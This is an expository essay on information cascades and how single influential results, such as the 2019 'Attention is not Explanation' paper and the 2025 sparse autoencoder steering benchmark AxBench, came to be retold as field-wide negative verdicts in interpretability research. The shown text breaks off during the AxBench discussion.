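# How influential posts and information cascades turn single results into field-wide negative verdicts

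## What an information cascade is, and how one result can start it

An information cascade occurs when people choosing in sequence follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so the later choices add no information. Economists introduced the idea in 1992 to explain fads and other sudden conformity. It can also explain how a research method gets a bad reputation on very little evidence.

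For example, a doctoral student plans to spend a month on a technique for reading the internal states of a language model. A colleague tells her that the technique doesn't work and that a well-known laboratory wrote a post about it. The colleague has read only the post's summary, and the student has read none of it, but she doesn't want to risk a month, so she picks another project. Some months later, she tells a newcomer who asks about the technique that people have moved on, and now three people hold the same opinion without having tested it.

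A single laboratory's result can lead many researchers to share a negative verdict, the belief that a method does not work or is not worth pursuing. The verdict may well be correct, since the laboratory may have done careful work, but the number of people who hold it is a poor guide to the amount of evidence behind it. This problem matters in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs, and in oversight research, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. A researcher in either field can try only a few of the proposed methods and learns about the rest from others.

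### Seeing choices without seeing reasons

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees, such as the outcome of their own small test. They also see what the people before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Each person combines the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and takes the option that looks better. Nobody in the model wants to conform or is penalised for standing out. People copy earlier choices only because those choices are evidence about the signals of the people who made them.

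One of their examples is from academic publishing. A referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper has some reason to think worse of it. If he rejects it too, the referee at a third journal has even more reason to. Acceptance would end the process, so only a cascade of rejections can form.

Banerjee (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and his restaurant example shows how much evidence a cascade can hide. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone has a signal, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then receive signals in favour of B, and one receives a signal for A. That person happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a signal for A, which cancels her own signal for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as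 well. She would have gone there whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same calculation. All hundred people end up at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Banerjee calls this loss a "herd externality". The second person makes a sensible choice for herself, but it hides what she knew from everyone behind her. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have gone to B, and so would all the others. Banerjee's examples of people who go by what others are doing include academic researchers who choose a topic because it is currently "hot".

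### A worked example

Suppose a method works, but researchers initially think it equally likely to work or fail. Each runs one small private test, which gives the right answer with probability p = 0.7 and the wrong one with probability q = 1 − p = 0.3. They then announce, one after another, whether they will pursue the method or drop it. A researcher who finds the evidence balanced follows her own test result.

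Under Bayes' rule, each positive test multiplies the odds that the method works by p/q, which is 7/3, and each negative test divides them by the same number. The combined effect of the tests therefore depends only on the difference between the number of positive and negative results.

The first researcher follows her own test, so the second can infer her result from her choice. He follows his own test too, even if it conflicts with hers, because the two results then cancel out. The third researcher can therefore infer both earlier results. If both researchers dropped the method, she drops it too, even if her own test was positive, because the negative results still outnumber the positive by two to one. Since she would drop it whatever her test showed, others can't infer her result from her choice. The fourth researcher therefore has only the first two results and his own test to go on, as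 she did, and a cascade has started. If the first two researchers chose differently, their results cancel out and the third follows her own test, as the first did.

A cascade thus begins as soon as one side leads by two. In each pair of researchers, both tests are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42% of cases the process starts over. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

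q² / (p² + q²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%.

So about one time in six or seven, researchers abandon a method that works. The probability that a cascade has started by the tenth researcher is almost 99%. On average, one starts after between three and four tests, and the verdict is based on those tests however many people later share it. If 21 researchers had instead tested the method independently and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong about 2.6% of the time.

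These figures depend on the rule for ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when the evidence balances, which makes the second person's choice a less reliable guide to his signal. Their formula puts the chance of a wrong cascade at about 25% for the same p.

An outsider can also badly overestimate how firm the verdict is. If she arrives after twenty researchers in a row have dropped the method and assumes that each tested it independently, she would put the odds against it at more than 20 million to one. Only the first two researchers' choices carried information, and the odds based on their tests are 49 to 9.

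### When the first researcher is slightly better informed

Suppose the first researcher has a slightly better test, right 71% of the time, and everyone knows it. A second researcher whose own test disagrees with hers no longer faces a tie. The odds favour her answer by about 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51%, so he follows her. The third researcher can't learn anything from his choice and follows as well. Everyone else is then deferring to a single announcement, which means they adopt its conclusion because of who holds it, without examining the evidence. The group is now wrong whenever the first researcher is, 29% of the time.

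Here, one extra percentage point of accuracy for the first researcher nearly doubled the chance of a wrong verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that whenever the person with the most accurate signal decides first, all the others follow. They also showed that, when everyone else is equally accurate, everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest rather than slightly more. If the first researcher's accuracy were 0.69, for instance, the second would rely on his own test whenever the two disagreed, and the eventual chance of a wrong verdict would be about 20%.

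The same arithmetic for other levels of accuracy shows where deference costs most.

| Accuracy of each private test | Wrong cascade, all equally informed | Wrong verdict, first researcher one point better | Wrong majority among 21 independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 39% | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 29% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 19% | 0.1% |

Deferring to a marginally better first mover raises the error by about a quarter when tests are poor, but more than triples it when tests are good, because the followers then ignore better evidence.

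In the formal model, an influential post corresponds to a first mover whom others believe to be better informed. When a laboratory with a strong reputation announces that a method disappointed it, readers reasonably think the laboratory is slightly better placed to judge than they are, and that slight advantage is enough to start a cascade. Such a laboratory also has a reason to speak early. Bikhchandani and colleagues reasoned that everyone gains by waiting for others to decide, but that the best-informed person gains least and so tends to go first. They conceded that it is often unrealistic for the first mover to settle everything, and expected that in a more general version of the model the first mover would be disproportionately influential instead.

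Unlike the researchers in this example, the doctoral student never ran her test, which also fits the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that similar results hold when people must pay for their information. People gather it until a cascade starts, and those who come later imitate. A month-long test isn't worth running if neither outcome would change what she does next. In Banerjee's street, the ninety-nine signals for B existed, and someone could have learned of them by asking. In a field where tests take a lot of time or money, a cascade can prevent most of the evidence from being produced.

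### How people behave in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b"; the other held one "a" and two "b", so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. The experimenters chose an urn by throwing a die. Participants then took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, and announcing to the room which urn they thought it came from, earning money if they were right. By the formula above, the chance of a wrong cascade was 20%. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave someone good reason to go against their own draw. If the first two draws were misleading, the whole group could end up choosing the wrong urn.

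Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and extended it to groups that decided by majority and to a set-up that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. They too observed substantial cascades. However, matching choices do not prove that anyone ignored a signal, because people may all choose alike even when a strong enough signal would still have changed their minds. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, to tell the two situations apart.

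Later experiments showed that people depart from the model by trusting their own signal more than Bayes' rule warrants. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments and found that most people did not follow others when that was the better choice. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although a person who weighed the evidence correctly would switch once the odds passed one to one.

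In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a milder form of the bias in a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable the signals were, and those estimates could differ by chance from the true figures, which the experimenters had told participants. With the true figures, participants made the right choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, against 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. Half of them abandoned their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, rather than the earlier 68%. The bias cost participants little, because where they should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them.

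This stubbornness helps the group. When a person sticks to her own draw, people who choose later can infer it from her choice and use it. Laboratory groups should therefore be somewhat harder to mislead than the groups in the model. This may not apply as well to research, because participants in nearly all of these experiments were given a signal, while a researcher who has not run a test has no signal to overweight.

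### Why cascades break easily, in the model

In the worked example, a negative cascade rests on a lead of two, however many people have followed. If somebody then publishes one positive result, as reliable as a single private test, and everyone sees it, the lead falls to one. The next researcher whose own test comes out positive faces a tie and goes by her test, so her choice is informative again. Under the coin-toss rule of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a public result somewhat weaker than one private signal can break the cascade, because the second person in line may have joined the first by tossing a coin.

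The cascade that follows the better-informed first researcher is even more fragile, because it depends on an accuracy of 0.71 rather than 0.70. A contrary public result that is right 52% of the time would cancel that advantage, and the next researcher would rely on her own test again.

Bikhchandani and colleagues quantified how much public information helps a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the group ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. They regarded the ease with which new public information can overturn a cascade as what distinguishes information cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because dissenters suffer, or because a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, each additional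 follower makes the pattern firmer.

But the result assumes that everyone sees the new evidence and understands that the followers added none of their own. The outsider who thought all twenty researchers had run their own tests would dismiss a single contrary result.

Wrongly rejecting something is also harder to discover than wrongly adopting it, as two farming examples in the same paper illustrate. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers disliked the taste. They found out what was wrong with the corn because they had adopted it. In Iowa, farmers waited an average of nine years between first hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. Farmers who don't plant a seed don't learn its yield, just as researchers who drop a method don't learn where it would have worked.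 Correcting a negative cascade in research therefore requires evidence from someone who did not join it.

### Four things that look like a cascade

Widespread agreement that a method fails can come about in other ways, some of them entirely healthy.

Researchers who agree that a method fails may have reached that conclusion independently. If 21 groups tried the method and 17 found that it failed, the verdict is about as solid as such verdicts get. To an outsider, this agreement looks the same as a cascade. The difference is how many of the researchers tested the method themselves before they heard what others thought.

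Another possibility is that everyone has examined the same flawed evidence, as when 21 groups all run their tests on one data set with wrong labels. Even if each group relies on its own result and defers to no one, together they are no more reliable than a single group. In the worked example, their combined chance of error would stay at 30% instead of falling to 2.6%. A test on different data would help, but urging people to read the original work would not, because they have already read it.

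In a third pattern, people privately doubt the verdict but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Banerjee contrasted his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people gain by convincing a superior that they are right and so have a motive to herd that his model lacks. An anonymous survey should distinguish this pattern from a cascade, because people who are silent out of caution would report their doubts, while followers in a cascade would repeat the verdict they sincerely believe.

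Deference to experts is the hardest to tell from a cascade, since every follower in the model has a good reason to defer. The second researcher who follows the first is right 71% of the time rather than 70%. Deference helps the group only if the expert's advantage is large enough. An expert who is right 95% of the time leaves the followers with an error of 5%, compared with 15.5% in an ordinary cascade among equals. If the expert's accuracy is below 84.5%, the researchers would do better as a line of equals. The subject of the expertise also matters, because every result has a scope, meaning the models, tasks, data and variants of the method to which it applies. A laboratory may know far more than its readers about the task it tested but no more than they do about their own tasks.

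Actual cases usually combine these causes. Bikhchandani and colleagues said that in their own examples, penalties for dissent and the advantages of doing what others do often operate alongside the cascade.

### Does the model fit science?

An obvious objection to applying this model to science is that people in the model see only whether others adopted or rejected, while scientists publish data, methods and often code. Bikhchandani and colleagues also analysed the case where people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. Behaviour is the same until the point where a cascade would have begun. After that, each new signal still adds to what everyone knows, even if the person who received it does not act on it. A wrong verdict is therefore temporary, because enough contrary signals eventually accumulate to change everyone's mind.

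The objection holds for people who read the evidence, but for most papers, most people with an opinion have taken in only the conclusion. Someone who knows a paper by its title, or through a retelling (any later statement of the result, in a citation, post, talk or conversation), sees a choice that somebody made but not the evidence behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues made the same argument when they included scientific theories among their examples. Few people have checked the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory, so people accept the decisions of others, and a theory's success comes to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. In 2019 two users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked there for help understanding information cascades. Their first example was a biomedical claim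 that came to look well established because authors cited it from one another's papers without going back to the original evidence.

The people in the model also have only two options, whereas researchers can express degrees of confidence, and careful papers do. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged, citing work by Lee, that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range, because small differences between their choices then reveal their signals. Cascades depend on coarse messages such as "It doesn't work", and people often reduce a paper's findings to such a message when they retell them.

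The model also assumes that an option is equally good or bad for everyone, but a research method may fail for one purpose and work well for another. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to start later and to be less likely where people's needs differ, because other people's choices are then less relevant. They also warned that people who do not know how their predecessors' needs differ from their own may copy a choice that does not suit them. A verdict on a method would then spread to purposes that the original result did not cover.

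The model shows that a cascade can happen among sensible people. It cannot show that one did happen, and researchers seldom write down why they dropped a method. Five cases from interpretability and oversight research have left a written trail that allows at least a partial check:

- attention weights, as explanations of what a model does;
- steering with sparse autoencoders, which means changing a model's output through features that a small auxiliary network has found in its activations;
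- Google DeepMind's 2025 post on sparse autoencoders;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less informed judge;
- the faithfulness of chains of thought, or how far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

The same questions apply to each: what the paper measured and concluded, how others retold that conclusion, what the replies found through argument or new experiments, and whether the negative verdict was right. The last question needs a separate answer because a cascade can settle on the truth. Among equally informed researchers whose tests are right 70% of the time, it does so more than five times out of six.

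## "Attention is not Explanation": a 2019 title that became a rule

Attention weights set how much each part of a neural network's input counts towards its output. In the models that this dispute concerns, an encoder turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, its hidden state. An attention mechanism scores the hidden states and rescales the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The model multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total:

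h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here hₜ is the hidden state for word t, and αₜ is its weight.

Researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, often used attention weights to explain a model's predictions, with heatmaps that highlighted the heaviest words. If a model classed a film review as negative and gave most of the weight to the word "waste", a reader might conclude that this word caused the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. One of the two had previously presented attention as a way to interpret models.

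### Two experiments

Jain and Wallace used seven datasets for sorting texts into two classes, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also used two question-answering datasets and one for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that processes a text in both directions, so the hidden state for one word can carry information about all the other words. For comparison, they tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

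The first experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. For each text, Jain and Wallace compared the word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. It was 0.37 for film reviews, meaning the two rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. With the simpler encoder, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 and was about 0.65 for film reviews. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

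The second experiment tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace kept everything in a trained model fixed except the attention weights, which they shuffled among the words 100 times. They then searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both, on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

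"Attention is not Explanation" found alternative attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from discharge summaries, where moving weight away from a few words did change the prediction, probably because those words mark a positive case.

Jain and Wallace qualified their results. They did not treat gradients and leave-one-out as the truth about importance, and they said that how strongly attention should correlate with these measures was subjective. They noted that unimportant words might have added noise to the rankings. They had tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on BiLSTMs, and had left out tasks such as translation, where the output is also text. They also acknowledged that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They called attention's ability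 to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder.

The abstract described attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, although the average correlation was positive in every dataset and statistically significant for at least 99% of film reviews. A caption in the paper is closer to the data, stating that correlation tends to exist, "just weakly". The title mentions neither the strength of the correlation nor the type of model.

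### The reply

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter first responded to *Attention is not Explanation* in a blog post. After an online discussion, Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of the objections and thanked both critics in it. Wiegreffe and Pinter then replied to the revised version in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation experiment convincing and focused on the adversarial search.

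They argued that in a working model, the attention mechanism calculates the weights from the text and learns to do so together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace had instead set the weights separately for each text. This showed that other weights could give the same output, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. The search also had a lot of freedom, because the average film review had 179 words, which meant 179 weights to adjust and only one number to hold steady. Finally, readers could not judge how unusual the adversarial weights were without knowing how much attention varies between models trained in the same way.

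Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them with LSTM models on six of the seven two-class datasets. They began by giving every word the same weight. On the two news datasets, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention can't explain much about a model that does about as well without it, so they set both datasets aside. One of the two, a collection of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, had also given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations. But correlations were modest on the other datasets too, so this one doesn't account for their whole result.

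Next, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the attention weights stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, which made the adversarial differences there less impressive.

Their third test passed the learned weights to a simpler network that handles each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. For the fourth test, they trained a complete adversarial model, whose predictions had to stay close to the original's while its attention moved as far away as possible. Such models did exist. Some matched the original's F1 even though their attention diverged from it by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69. The differences were smaller than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed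 adversarial weights to the simple network as well, with these F1 scores:

| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

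On both film datasets, the original weights did best and the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights. Anaemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed to the adversarial weights being closer to the originals. The test is good evidence that learned attention picks out words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence that the LSTM based its own predictions on those words, which was the question Jain and Wallace had raised.

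Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs in some classification tasks, and conceded that this should make anyone cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. On the film sentences, their adversary could change the weights almost freely without affecting its predictions. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language summary of the reply, they warned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to test each task and model separately.

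### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a person. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that if the goal is a plausible explanation, it doesn't matter that another exists. For example, if a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", either phrase is a good reason to classify the review as negative.

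Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this complication, but thought that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement if attention is supposed to show how the input led to the output. If very different weights give the same prediction, the weights alone do not show how the input led to it.

Settling for plausible explanations can also mislead people. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to gendered words. The models still used those words, but the attention heatmaps no longer highlighted them, so people could wrongly conclude that the models were unbiased.

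The "waste" and "was" example is also a problem because "was" is not a plausible reason to dislike a film. Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder was responsible. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state for "was" can contain information about "waste", so a heatmap may highlight one word when the information came from another.

### A separate test with a similar result

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether removing attention weights changed a model's decision. Their models sorted film reviews, other customer reviews and online questions into five or ten classes. The researchers set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In models that weighted whole sentences, removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in more than four-fifths of documents it did not change the decision.

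They then removed items in order of weight until the decision flipped. If the weights were a good guide to importance, a few removals should have been enough, but it often took many. Ranking the items by gradient tended to flip the decision sooner. In each of 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped it first on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Attention still often beat a random order. In models without an encoder, where each hidden state comes from a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy and "by no means a fail-safe" indicator of importance.

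Serrano and Smith had talked with Jain and Wallace, but they used a different test and mostly different data and models, so in the cascade model's terms they added a private signal. Both studies found that attention was a better guide when the encoder did not mix information between words, which supports the suspicion about "was".

However, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), by Vashishth and colleagues, points out that both studies relied mostly on text classification, where models often do just as well with equal attention weights. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if they all tested a task in which attention matters little. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth's team found that in translation, and in tasks that compare two texts, altering the weights hurt performance considerably and attention did correlate with other measures of importance. These results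 don't settle the matter, because Jain and Wallace had found only modest correlations in question answering and in their sentence-pair task.

Bibal and colleagues tabulated 28 contributions to the debate and found that whether attention counts as explanation depended on the task, the model and the definition of explanation. Some contributions strengthened the negative case. Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled attention weights in LSTMs on several tasks and, like Jain and Wallace, saw little change in the output. They then modified the LSTM so that its hidden states differed more from one another, and its attention became more faithful. Neely and colleagues challenged the correlation test that even Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. They found that several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another, and argued that agreement between methods should not be a criterion.

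In a recurrent text classifier such as a BiLSTM, a heatmap of attention weights is not reliable evidence of which words produced the prediction. That narrow verdict has held up well, but nobody has established the broader claim that attention cannot explain a model's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a mathematical study from 2024, reports no definitive theoretical support for either side.

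### How later papers retold it

Some later papers stated the broader verdict, or something close to it, as the finding. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) says that Jain and Wallace "proved that attention is not consistent with other explainability metrics". It also reverses their adversarial result. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that produced the same result, but the survey describes weights "similar to those of the trained model" that produce a different one.

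*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) cites Jain and Wallace and two other papers for the claim that attention-based explanations "cannot be correlated with other explanation methods". Jain and Wallace's average correlations were all positive, and none of their models was a large language model. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) says they found that attention weights "do not tend to correlate with important features", in a sentence that doesn't mention any type of model.

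Some of this broadening began with Jain and Wallace themselves. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, repeat the original abstract's claim that attention weights are "frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of feature importance". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that the answer to both of the original research questions was "No, largely they do not". Jain and Wallace used the words "largely do not" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they answered the first question with "Only weakly and inconsistently". Someone who read only the abstract would not have learned about the BiLSTMs or that simpler encoders did better.

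Other authors kept the finding's original scope. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) names the BiLSTM and the tasks. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. There was exaggeration on both sides. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) credits the LSTM's weights with "significantly better performance" than weights the simple network learned, although their scores on the film sentences were 0.824 and 0.817.

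The title probably helped the broad version spread. It is short and memorable, and it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no statement, the kind of coarse message that cascades depend on. Wiegreffe and Pinter's abstract even gives the title as the paper's claim. Their own title makes sense only to someone who knows the first one, and its double negative expresses a modest conclusion, that earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. Both teams accepted the weak correlations and the existence of alternative weights, but people who remember only the titles could easily think that the teams flatly disagreed.

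### Citations of the paper and the reply

The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter was widely cited. Wiegreffe reports more than 1,100 citations in *Research Statement*, an undated document that lists work from 2024, while an undated page on Awesome LLM Papers, a website that catalogues research, lists only 766. Because these counts differ so much, comparing the reply's citations with the original's would mean little unless both figures came from the same index on the same day. In March 2026, the ranking site Paper Digest placed the original, by Jain and Wallace, fourth among the most influential papers from the 2019 conference where it appeared.

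Whether later authors cite the two papers together matters more for the cascade explanation. Bastings and Filippova cite both, as do Bibal and colleagues, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. We can't estimate a citation rate from these five, because their writers were discussing the dispute itself and so were especially likely to know the reply, and Bibal and colleagues reviewed only works that draw on both papers. Someone who mentions attention in passing may cite just one. Still, specialists usually seem to cite both, which weakens the case for a cascade among them.

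In a cascade, people also stop adding evidence, but here the first paper prompted much new work. Even Akula and Zhu, whose title is the most sweeping, ran their own experiments with human participants. Bibal and colleagues credit the debate with starting the search for more faithful kinds of attention. In 2020, all four researchers from the two original teams published a paper together on models whose explanations are faithful by construction. A cascade may still have occurred among people outside this literature who heard the title and stopped using attention heatmaps, but they would have left little written trace.

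### From reading weights to changing them

Most of the 2019 experiments used networks with only one or two layers of attention. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have many layers, each with several attention heads that calculate their own weights. Serrano and Smith had warned that such variants might behave differently. Some researchers have used the weights to describe a transformer's general behavior rather than to explain single predictions. Clark and colleagues, for instance, found heads that connect verbs with their objects, and Bibal and colleagues accept this kind of finding as an explanation of the model as a whole.

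Researchers can also test whether a head matters by altering it and seeing if the output changes. This avoids the main objection to heatmaps because the result doesn't depend on how the head's weights look. Wiegreffe and colleagues later took this approach, removing or replacing parts of language models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They traced the answers largely to a small number of attention heads. Some heads in the later layers promoted the correct choice, while others favoured the wrong ones.

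## Two papers of January 2025 on sparse autoencoders, and the replies

Steering a model means changing its output by altering its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would show them which activations to alter, and how. In January 2025, one paper reported that SAEs steer worse than much simpler methods, and another reported that the usual scores for SAEs are about the same for a trained model and one with random weights. Both papers became part of the case that SAEs do not work, although they addressed different questions.

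### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. According to a widely held hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list, with slight overlap between directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions by rewriting the list as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

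The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present and sets weak values to zero, so most features are inactive for any given token. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant learned in training, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the original list x. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training reduces this error but also penalises active features, so the SAE represents each token with only a few of them.

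Suppose a model uses only two numbers per token, and x is (4.1, 3.9). An SAE might have a "bridge" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and strength 5, and a "fog" feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 1. If b is zero, they add up to (4, 3) + (0, 1) = (4, 4), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). Real SAEs lose more. *Methodological disaster zone*, an undated page from Stanford, attributes the loss to the pressure to keep most features inactive. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga says SAEs capture about 80% of the variation.

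SAEs are attractive mainly because they find features in ordinary text, without labelled examples of any concept. The features therefore come without names. To label one, researchers usually give another language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask for a short description. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

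To steer with a feature, researchers multiply its direction by a chosen strength, add the result to the activations at some layer, and run the rest of the model as usual. In the example, adding the bridge direction at strength 10 moves the token from (4.1, 3.9) to (12.1, 9.9). Some researchers instead fix the feature's own strength at a chosen value. In a well-known demonstration from 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a feature to turn a model's responses towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

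A feature's label describes the text that activates it, which can differ from the feature's effect on the text that follows. Steering depends on that effect, and much of the dispute was about this difference.

### What AxBench tested

Earlier comparisons of steering methods were small and covered only a few methods. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each of the four model-layer pairs, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, and SAE steering had to use the feature that each label belonged to.

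They compared the SAEs with several baselines, simpler or more established methods that a new one ought to beat. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. For finetuning, they trained the model further on examples containing the concept. Other methods used 144 labelled examples to calculate a direction to add to the activations, as with an SAE feature. The simplest, difference in means, takes the average activation of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property, also supplies a direction. Wu and colleagues introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and steering.

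Each steered model responded to ten general instructions per concept, at 14 steering strengths. Another language model rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The ratings on five of the instructions determined the best strength for that concept, and the ratings on the other five gave the final score.

The score for a response is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

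score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Three ratings of 2 give a score of 2. If one rating drops to 1, the score is 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If one rating drops to 0, the score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33. An answer therefore scores 0 if it is fluent and relevant but never mentions the concept, or if it mentions the concept in every line but ignores the instruction. This is a hard test for steering methods, because stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for all of them.

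| Method | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
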